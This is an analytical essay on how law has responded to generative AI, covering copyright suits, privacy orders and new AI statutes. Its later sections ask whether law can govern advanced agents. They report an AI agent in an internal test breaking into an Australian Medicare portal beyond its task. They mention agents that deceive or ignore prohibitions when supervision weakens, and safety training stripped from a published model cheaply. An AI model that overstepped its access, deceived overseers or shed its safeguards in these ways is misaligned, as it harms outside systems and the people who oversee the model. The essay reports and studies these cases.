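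The DAO supports her view. Its principle that "the code is the only rule" did not survive its first large theft, because people who lose money want someone to appeal to.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as law. If a vote of ether holders and a platform's terms of service both count, then law of some kind will always appear and no evidence could show otherwise. Cohen's argument makes it likely that somebody will make rules, but it doesn't show that a parliament will make them or that copyright and income tax in particular had to survive.

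### Whom the surviving regimes serve

A regime can keep its name and statutes while its benefits shift to different people. The most common complaint about copyright concerns creators. Litman writes that "oodles of money" enter the system, but that intermediaries siphon off most of it before it reaches creators, on terms the intermediaries keep secret. Samuelson and Hashimoto cite surveys in which authors report falling incomes, and Zittrain thinks that artists are generally no better off than before the internet. But Litman also says that most of what was wrong with copyright in 1994 was still wrong in 2019, so copyright was already serving creators poorly.

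The change is clearer for readers and listeners. Someone who bought a record in 1990 could lend it, sell it or leave it to a friend without the record company's permission, but a subscriber in 2026 can do none of these things with the music they stream. Chander and Sunder add that rights owners now police what fans do with stories they love, partly through trademark law. The estate of J. R. R. Tolkien acted against a summer camp based on *The Lord of the Rings*, and Netflix sent a jokingly worded but serious legal letter to a temporary *Stranger Things*-themed bar in Chicago. Barlow's forecast still fails, because copyright owners ended up with more legal control than they had when he wrote.

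Tax has shifted too, as company tax rates fell and contributions from wages rose. The Federal Trade Commission settles many privacy cases by making the company promise to run a proper privacy programme and hire an auditor to confirm it. According to Cohen, outsiders can seldom verify the auditors' reports, and the companies largely define for themselves what an adequate programme is.

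## How law has responded to generative AI so far

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music after training on huge numbers of existing works, has prompted new forecasts about law. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology popular, on 30 November 2022. Most of the forecasts are too recent to judge conclusively, but the four years of lawsuits, regulators' orders and statutes since then are enough to judge some of their claims.

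### Forecasts made since 2022

In 2023 the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley published a draft article called "How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down". He argued that AI would do most of the work that copyright exists to reward, and that copyright would not protect it. Human creativity would move into the instructions, or prompts, that people type. Quite different prompts can produce similar pictures, so similarity would no longer be good evidence of copying. Courts might then have to abandon their usual test for infringement.

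The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, forecast nearly the reverse in October 2023. It told the US Copyright Office that "actual or potential copyright liability" would either kill or significantly hamper the development of AI models.

In a television interview in May 2023, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that nobody in government could "get it right" when regulating AI and that the industry should set the first rules.

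Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, wrote in April 2025 that all intellectual property law should go. Like Barlow's demands, this cannot be scored.

### Whether developers may train on copyrighted works

Generative AI raises the copyright questions of whether developers may use works for training without permission and whether anyone can own what a model produces. To train a model, a developer copies books and web pages onto its own machines. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the next word well.

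American developers say this copying is fair use. To decide whether it is, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one that makes something new for a different purpose, is more likely to qualify.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, since Anthropic used them to build a system that writes new text rather than to republish them. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he ruled that it had no right to download millions of books from pirate sites and keep them in a permanent library.

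Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers get about $3,000 a book and have filed claims for about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). At the statutory rates of $750 to $150,000 a work, losing at trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement covers past copying and gives Anthropic no licence for the future. It also means no appeal court will review what Alsup said about training.

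Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a suit by Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors, but he disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that he thought training on copyrighted books would be illegal in most cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm lawyers call market dilution. Meta won because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of it. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the cases, attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

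Alsup had compared the complaint about competition to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria replied that a schoolchild cannot turn out countless competing books in almost no time. This disagreement will probably decide the larger cases. Chhabria gives weight to the market factor, which concerns how the copying affects the author's sales, but copyright has never protected authors from new books that copy nothing of theirs. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, a law firm's comparison, notes that Alsup's position is consistent with earlier decisions of the appeals court above both judges.

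The authors suing Meta wanted to appeal at once, but in July 2026 Chhabria made them wait until the issue can be appealed together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The remaining claim is similar to those Napster faced. Meta downloaded pirated books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each downloader's computer also uploads pieces to others. Meta says the uploading was an unavoidable part of a fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a Meta engineer wrote a script to stop some of the uploading, and that in September a judge ordered Meta to hand over the logs of commands typed on its servers.

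### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a defunct company that had built a search engine for lawyers. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross's rival was Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross trained its program like this:

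1. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments.
2. The writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes.
3. They marked each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great ones were most often those that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. The program learned from the memos which passages answer which questions.

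Users of Ross's search engine never saw a headnote, only passages from judgments, which nobody owns. But Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it. The court agreed with the trial judge that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

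Critics dispute that the headnotes deserved copyright protection. A headnote has to state a rule of law accurately, and there are few ways to do that. Under the merger doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the expression. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong.

The ruling helps publishers less than the result suggests, because the court stressed that Ross's program was not generative. OpenAI can argue that its models write new text. Publishers can answer that Ross lost largely because it wanted to replace the source of its training material, and that a chatbot summarising the news likewise replaces the newspapers it was trained on.

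That argument is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued it and Microsoft that December. Stein has a dozen similar cases, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November and had not ruled by then. According to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If a court found infringement of all of them and awarded the usual minimum of $750 each, damages would total $8.1 billion.

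### Whether a model contains copies

European courts have focused more on the finished model than on its training. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers, within a week, on whether a trained model can contain copies of copyrighted works.

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. It still argued that the model was itself an illegal copy imported into the country. The High Court rejected that argument on 4 November, reasoning that the model's weights do not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions that produced images with its watermark. The judge later allowed an appeal on whether the model is a copy.

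On 11 November a Munich court decided a case between OpenAI and GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers. It concerned the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT produced almost word for word after simple prompts. The court inferred that the model contains the lyrics in some form, and held that this counts as reproduction even though nobody can locate them in the weights. A 2019 EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them unless the owner objects, but the court held that this does not cover a model memorising a work. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the user. OpenAI appealed.

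The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Getty had no evidence comparable to the lyrics in the Munich case. Both courts applied old definitions of a copy, as American judges did with computer memory. The Munich approach would give developers a strong reason to stop their models from reproducing songs, but much less reason to stop training on them.

### Who owns what a machine makes

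Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied in 2018 to register copyright in a picture and named his machine as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal. The court reasoned that the copyright statute assumes a human author, since, for example, the term runs for the author's life plus 70 years and the author's heirs inherit certain rights. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

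Most people who use AI are not in Thaler's position, because they write prompts and choose among the results. The Copyright Office decided in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. Human selection, arrangement and editing can still be protected. In 2023 the Office registered the text and layout of Kristina Kashtanova's comic book but not the pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. Some other countries grant copyright more readily. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-made picture in 2023, and a British statute of 1988 gave copyright in works with no human author to whoever made the arrangements for them.

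Lemley was therefore right, in the United States, that copyright would not protect the parts of a work generated by AI. His more radical suggestion, that courts might have to abandon the similarity test, has not come true. The Munich court, for example, compared lyrics in the ordinary way. Lemley did not say when he expected these changes.

His article also points to the most likely way for copyright to shrink without being repealed, which is that people could come to prefer works that nobody owns. Listeners had not yet made that shift in November 2025, when the streaming service Deezer said that about a third of the tracks it received each day were entirely machine-made. Those tracks drew only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays fraudulent.

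### Lawsuits and licences

Copyright owners had filed 128 American lawsuits against AI companies by 19 July 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026). In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight more that month. Harfield writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, but anyone can check the filings.

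Many of the same owners also sell licences. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023. News Corp followed in May 2024 with a deal that the Wall Street Journal, which it owns, valued at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times signed a licensing deal with Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI. In music, the three major record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal has since settled with Udio, and Warner with both, in return for licensed services. EFF puts the market for training data at $2.5 billion.

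This resembles what happened after Napster and with Content ID, where copyright owners sued and then took a share of the income. But the licences are weaker evidence than they seem, because some developers are paying for current news or to avoid lawsuits, not for a legal right to train. The price of a licence also depends on the fair use rulings, since a developer that is allowed to train for free has less reason to pay.

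The rulings also depend partly on the licences. If selling training data is a market that copyright protects, unlicensed training harms it. The trial judge in the Ross case accepted this. Chhabria called the reasoning circular, because copyright holders have a legal right to that market only if training needs their permission. Alsup said the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. EFF objects instead that compulsory licensing would leave AI development to wealthy companies.

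Andreessen Horowitz's forecast about potential liability has held up badly. Developers have faced that risk since 2022, and Anthropic paid the largest known settlement in American copyright history, but Anthropic and its rivals have kept releasing stronger models. The forecast about actual liability is still untested, because no American court has yet made the developer of a generative model pay for the training itself.

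### Data protection

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. It said that OpenAI had no legal ground for training on the data, did not tell people about this use and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service four weeks later after adding a privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age question.

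Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In January 2025 the authority ordered a block on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose owners said European law did not apply to them. Later that year it fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million.

Ireland's data protection regulator limited AI training without issuing fines. In 2024 it went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over three months that year. Meta paused its training plans at the regulator's request. But in December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities jointly advised that a developer can sometimes rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent. Meta began training on public posts in May 2025 and provided a form for people to object. A German court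 refused a consumer group's request to stop the training.

The regulators changed how developers inform people and, for a while, which data they used, but they did not prevent the training. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would write the "legitimate interest" ground for AI into law.

Some GDPR rights also fit this technology poorly. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people demand corrections. ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details about his home town and children. In 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator on his behalf. A company can correct a line in a database, but it has no equivalent way to correct a statement that a model produces from billions of weights, though it can retrain the model, filter its answers or let it look things up. Bennett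 Moses would class the GDPR requirement as a rule that misses its target, and courts or legislatures can still adjust it.

### New statutes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, but a chatbot has many uses, so legislators added duties for general-purpose models in 2023. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers must have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' objections to copying, and publish a summary of their training data.

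The EU has postponed the Act's main duties, which concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people.

American states started with less regulation and have added to it. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable in court for failing to. He signed a milder bill a year later.

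| Law | Adopted | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | 2025 to 2028, in stages | Bans some uses and regulates general-purpose models and high-risk uses |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
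| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Add a yearly independent audit |

American states are tightening laws that cover only the largest developers, while Europe is loosening a broader law. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. That is less than 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state.

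Congress has passed no general AI statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the Justice Department sided with the developers on copyright, telling the New York court that training should not expose them to broad liability. But in May 2025 a draft report from the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, said that some commercial training would go beyond fair use. Trump dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the next day, and she sued.

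Schmidt was wrong if he meant that governments could not write rules for AI before the industry did. It is not possible to score whether they got the rules right, but the EU's delays give him some support, because its officials had not finished the technical standards that companies would need to comply with the high-risk rules.

### How long the response took

Barlow thought law would fall ever further behind technology. If he was right, law should respond more slowly to generative AI than it did to the web. The table measures the response to the web from April 1993, when Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, appeared, and the response to generative AI from the release of ChatGPT.

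| American response | Web | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading early copyright ruling | 2 years 7 months (Netcom) | 2 years 7 months (Bartz) |
| First federal statute | 2 years 10 months (ban on indecent speech) | 2 years 6 months (Take It Down Act) |
| Federal copyright statute | 5 years 6 months (DMCA) | None after 4 years |

The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request, a procedure that resembles the DMCA's. The first two federal statutes on generative AI both dealt with sexual material, and legislators evidently find it easier to agree on that subject than on questions of money.

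The exact match in the first row is partly luck, and different starting points would change the figures. Counting from 1991, when Tim Berners-Lee released the first browser to the public, would add almost two years to the web's times. Generative models also existed before ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 and waited more than six years for the appeal ruling. Japan's rule on training came before the chatbots, since the country amended its copyright law in 2018 to allow copying for data analysis.

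The courts and Congress have moved at about the same pace as in the 1990s, so the figures do not support the idea of a widening gap. Congress would match the DMCA's pace if it passed a copyright law for AI by the end of May 2028. However, a statute may take effect well after it passes. The DMCA's safe harbor took effect on the day President Clinton signed it, but the last of the EU's duties for high-risk AI will apply five years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, if the EU does not postpone them again.

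## Whether the record carries over to advanced AI

If Congress and the courts are responding to generative AI about as fast as they responded to the web, it is tempting to conclude that law will survive AI as it survived the internet. That conclusion depends on four premises about why law survived before:

1. Officials could find people and firms to hold responsible for what the technology did.
2. New technologies took decades to change society, so even slow laws arrived in time.
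3. Powerful groups wanted the law to work and pressed officials to enforce it.
4. Courts and agencies kept their own ability to investigate, decide and enforce.

Copyright, income tax and privacy law had all four advantages for most of the period. The argument carries over to advanced AI only if AI preserves those advantages. The hardest test is the AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by searching websites and running programs.

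### The break-in at an Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research spending on medicines in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) recounts what happened, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands on the server without a password, read some program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

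The break-in happened on 18 June. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI noticed it 54 days later and told the government 30 days after that. The company emailed a public tip-off inbox, although it had dozens of staff in Australia and a lobbying firm. Officials opened the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived.

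Nobody doubted that OpenAI was answerable for the incident, but its legal responsibility was harder to establish. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the incident was "completely unacceptable", and the company apologised and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an offence such as unauthorised access to data requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent is not a legal person and can have neither, so a prosecutor would have to prove what the company intended or knew about an act that nobody there had ordered.

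Australian law offers a way round this, because a court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose culture tolerated the offence. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned that the company was not monitoring its tests properly and were ignored, which is the kind of evidence a prosecutor would want. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him on 10 November whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

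That day the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the break-in. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models cause harm that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls this a world first, but Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government also plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties. These are still plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no duty to report incidents and set no date for one.

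The first premise therefore held, but only because OpenAI had kept its logs, searched them and reported itself. Stone objects that AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did, and wants disclosure to be a legal duty. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), similarly called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also admitted that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious hackers, not for incidents like this one.

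OpenAI was like a taxpayer whose income nobody else reports, and taxpayers misstate that kind of income far more often than wages. A duty to disclose helps only if someone outside the company can detect violations.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the models on their own machines. A developer cannot recall a published model any more than Phil Zimmermann could recall PGP, and other people can remove its safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, using one graphics processor.

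If an unknown person had run such a model against the Medicare portal, no company would have had logs to search. Investigators would have had to start from traces on the server, as they do with any hacker. The law would still apply to that person, as it applies to the owner of a printed gun, but officials would have to find them first.

Intermediaries also help the law reach advanced AI. The largest models need expensive chips, and most people who use them rent computers from a cloud company, which can check customers' identities and cut them off. In 2024 the American government proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. This control will weaken as smaller models improve, because people can run those at home.

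Other agents may have no clear principal, meaning a person they act for. Someone could give an agent a digital currency account to pay for its own computers, set it a vague goal and leave it unsupervised. The nearest precedent is Tornado Cash, a program that nobody could switch off. Courts still convicted two of its developers, but they had built a tool for one job. The publisher of a general-purpose model can argue, as Cox did, that it neither intended nor controlled what a stranger did with it.

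So the first premise is strong for agents that large companies run themselves and weak for altered copies of published models. Most known serious incidents involved large companies, but those are also the ones someone was able to disclose.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

One response is to design agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers make agents refuse to break a central set of laws, including criminal law, whatever their users tell them. Agents would have legal duties but no legal rights. The proposal concerns very capable systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* repeats the article's definition of an agent as a system that can do "anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as a human expert.

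The best case for the proposal concerns governments. A ruler who gives an illegal order needs officials, soldiers and clerks to carry it out, and some of them refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI agents that obey every instruction would remove that check even if no statute changed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (*AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, 2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents obey the law before giving them official power.

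Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that AI agents could have legal duties without being legal persons. Spanish law already gives duties to some entities that aren't legal persons, such as a dead person's estate, which can owe tax before the heirs accept it. Whether agents can be made to follow the law reliably is more doubtful. In experiments, capable agents have deceived people and ignored prohibitions, so an agent might obey the law during testing and stop when supervision weakens.

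It can also be hard to know what the law is. A law-following agent asked to copy a million books for training would have found different guidance in the rulings Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria issued in the same week. Breaking into a government server is a much easier case, and an agent that reliably refused to do it would have prevented the Medicare incident. The proposal seems most useful for plain prohibitions of this kind, in models whose owners want it to work. It would not stop someone from downloading a model and training the refusals out.

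### Whether law still has decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best case that the record carries over to advanced AI. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained a tool that people controlled. They distinguish three stages: the invention of a method, the products built on it, and diffusion, the slow process in which people and organisations take up the products and rearrange their work. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and people writing simple apps with it as early adoption.

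New technologies have generally spread slowly. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the 1890s at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine. If AI follows this pattern, courts and legislatures will have time to make mistakes and correct them, as they did during the fifteen years when music revenue fell.

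*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that slow arrival does not show that a technology resembles earlier ones. Even a sympathetic review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend each other's work, says that the argument does not cover laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

The Medicare break-in exposes a different gap in the diffusion argument. It happened during a test inside the company that built the agent, before any customer had used it for such a task. The organisations that would adopt AI may well be slow and careful, but the agency that ran the portal had not adopted any. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about jobs, schools and courts, where someone has to decide to use AI. It applies much less to harm to outsiders, who have no say in the pace of adoption.

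Australia's response was quick compared with earlier cases. The government accepted the review's recommendations two months after OpenAI's email and expects to legislate in 2027. But legislators are still writing rules for the previous kind of product, as the EU did with its AI Act before chatbots arrived. The American state laws of 2025 and 2026 had barely taken effect when agents were breaking into outside systems. Some decisions leave no time for law. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* describes how, in September 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had made up, though officials found the error in time.

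The second premise has weakened but not failed. Law can probably keep up with AI's use in ordinary workplaces, but a response time of two to five years may be too long for harms that come straight from laboratories.

### Whether powerful groups would still want law

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, they need people less. Each step can make sense for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its staff while rivals automate may go bankrupt. The laws could stay on the books while fewer and fewer people had the means to make officials apply them.

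Personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages, supply about half of the average OECD country's tax revenue. If wages disappeared and companies made up the whole loss, they would pay more than five times as much corporate income tax as they did in 2023. The government would then depend far less on its voters' work and far more on a few firms.

The same figures support a more hopeful view, because a finance ministry losing half its revenue has a strong reason to pursue those firms. Governments collected more tax in 2024 than they did when Rees-Mogg predicted they would lose that revenue.

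Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on nothing stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including this one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines. Millions of people who have lost their jobs still have votes, and can strike or riot before they become powerless. It is hard to say whether they would act early enough. The New York drivers who won minimum pay were still driving when they organised, and drivers already replaced by software would have had less to bargain with.

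AI companies need law because they depend on contracts, trade secret protection and investors who trust their accounts. Some of their leaders also say they want slower AI development. The Lowy Institute reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, with support from Altman and Elon Musk, though it adds that the timing may have suited Anthropic's planned share sale.

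The third premise should therefore hold best for property and contract law, which the strongest firms need. It is less likely to hold for labour and privacy law, because the people those laws protect get their influence largely from being needed. A legal regime can also survive while its benefits move to someone else, as has already happened with copyright.

### Courts and agencies that use the technology

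The record is least useful for assessing the fourth premise. Courts and agencies now use AI for reading, drafting and deciding, whereas file-sharing services such as Napster were not used to write judgments or assess benefits claims.

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey expect AI's effect on institutions to be ruinous. They say that institutions such as courts, universities and the press work, and can adapt, because people inside them acquire expertise, argue with each other and answer for the result. AI systems, in their account, erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, introduces their argument as locating the problem in the design of the systems, not only in their misuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions*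 (2025) quotes their view that AI has put democratic institutions "on death row".

In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors, and later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to draft them. Lawyers have submitted hundreds of documents citing cases that do not exist. Staff cuts could make such errors harder to catch, because the people most likely to notice them would be gone. The American tax service lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025, and the Treasury secretary told Congress that the AI boom would help the agency collect taxes.

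Australia has a longer example, from the agency whose portal OpenAI's agent later broke into. From 2015, the agency's predecessor used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The program divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and sent a demand if the result didn't match what the person had reported for each one. As a result, people with irregular work could appear to have cheated. The scheme, known as Robodebt, raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

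Robodebt supports Hartzog and Silbey's point about cutting decisions short, since staff had previously checked such cases by hand. But the scheme used only simple arithmetic, so this harm doesn't require advanced AI. The legal system also corrected it. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt of this kind was unlawful, a class action won refunds and compensation, and a royal commission held public hearings. The correction took more than four years and depended on lawyers, judges and witnesses who understood the scheme better than the software's defenders did.

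There are two other reasons to doubt the forecast. A Jotwell review of the article observes that public trust in institutions had already been falling year after year, which makes it hard to isolate AI's share of the damage. AI may also help people whom the courts now serve badly. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that poor Americans got too little legal help or none for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. A chatbot that is usually right could be better for them than no help at all, if courts can cope with the extra cases.

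Like Froomkin's forecast about privacy, Hartzog and Silbey's is conditional and has no date. They warn of dissolution "without rules" to limit AI.

### Forecasts that law would run itself

In the 2010s, other writers expected AI to improve legal institutions so much that the institutions would hardly need people to interpret the law. These forecasts can be scored the same way as the earlier ones.

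In "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett forecast that machines would end the choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60, is easy to follow but fits some situations badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, fits every situation, but drivers learn what it required only when a court tells them afterwards. Casey and Niblett expected that legislators would set a goal, software would predict how best to reach it in each case, and citizens would receive precise instructions, which they called microdirectives. For example, a dashboard might show the lawful speed for a particular driver on a particular road in the rain.

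Some of the technology exists. Motorway signs adjust limits to traffic, and since July 2024 every new car sold in the EU has had to include a system that warns the driver about the speed limit. But the system reports an ordinary limit that applies to everyone, and the driver can override it. The forecast has been wrong about the law so far, since legislatures still write rules and standards, though it set no deadline. People may also dislike a limit that differs from their neighbour's and that they cannot look up in advance.

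In 2016, Benjamin Alarie forecast a "legal singularity," in which more data and better prediction methods would make legal uncertainty obsolete and anyone could learn at once how the law applied to them. He and Niblett had co-founded Blue J, a company that sells predictions about tax law, so they had a commercial interest as well as relevant experience.

Computer programs predict legal outcomes well on narrow questions with many past cases, such as whether a worker counts as an employee. They did less well on harder questions, at least before the current generation of AI. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built a program that correctly predicted about 70% of the United States Supreme Court's decisions over two centuries, only a few percentage points better than a simple baseline.

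Better models will predict case outcomes more accurately, but uncertainty returns for two reasons. When both sides can predict a result, they tend to settle, so the cases that reach a judge are mostly the doubtful ones. New technology also keeps raising questions that no past case covers, as AI training has done in copyright. Alarie's forecast is rated "partly right" on the technology and "wrong" on the law so far, though its date hasn't come.

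AI has moved further into private dispute resolution. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The software drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews and issues it. Both parties have to agree to use the software. Software could displace a lot of court work this way without any legislature voting for it.

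### Three questions with dates

"AI will make law obsolete" can't be scored as it stands. It does not say which law, how anyone would recognise obsolescence or when it will happen. These questions each test part of the claim and have answers that anyone will be able to look up:

1. Will at least 19 of the OECD's 38 member countries collect less tax in 2035 than in 2025, after inflation?
2. By 31 December 2030, will a court or regulator anywhere have convicted, fined or issued another binding order against a company over a computer break-in that its AI agent carried out without instructions?
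3. By 31 December 2030, will any OECD country let software issue binding judgments in contested civil cases without a human judge's approval?

A "yes" to the first question would suggest that tax law was failing. A "no" to the second would be worrying, because it could mean that hacking laws were losing their practical effect when the hacker is an AI agent. A "yes" to the third would mean that software had displaced some judges.

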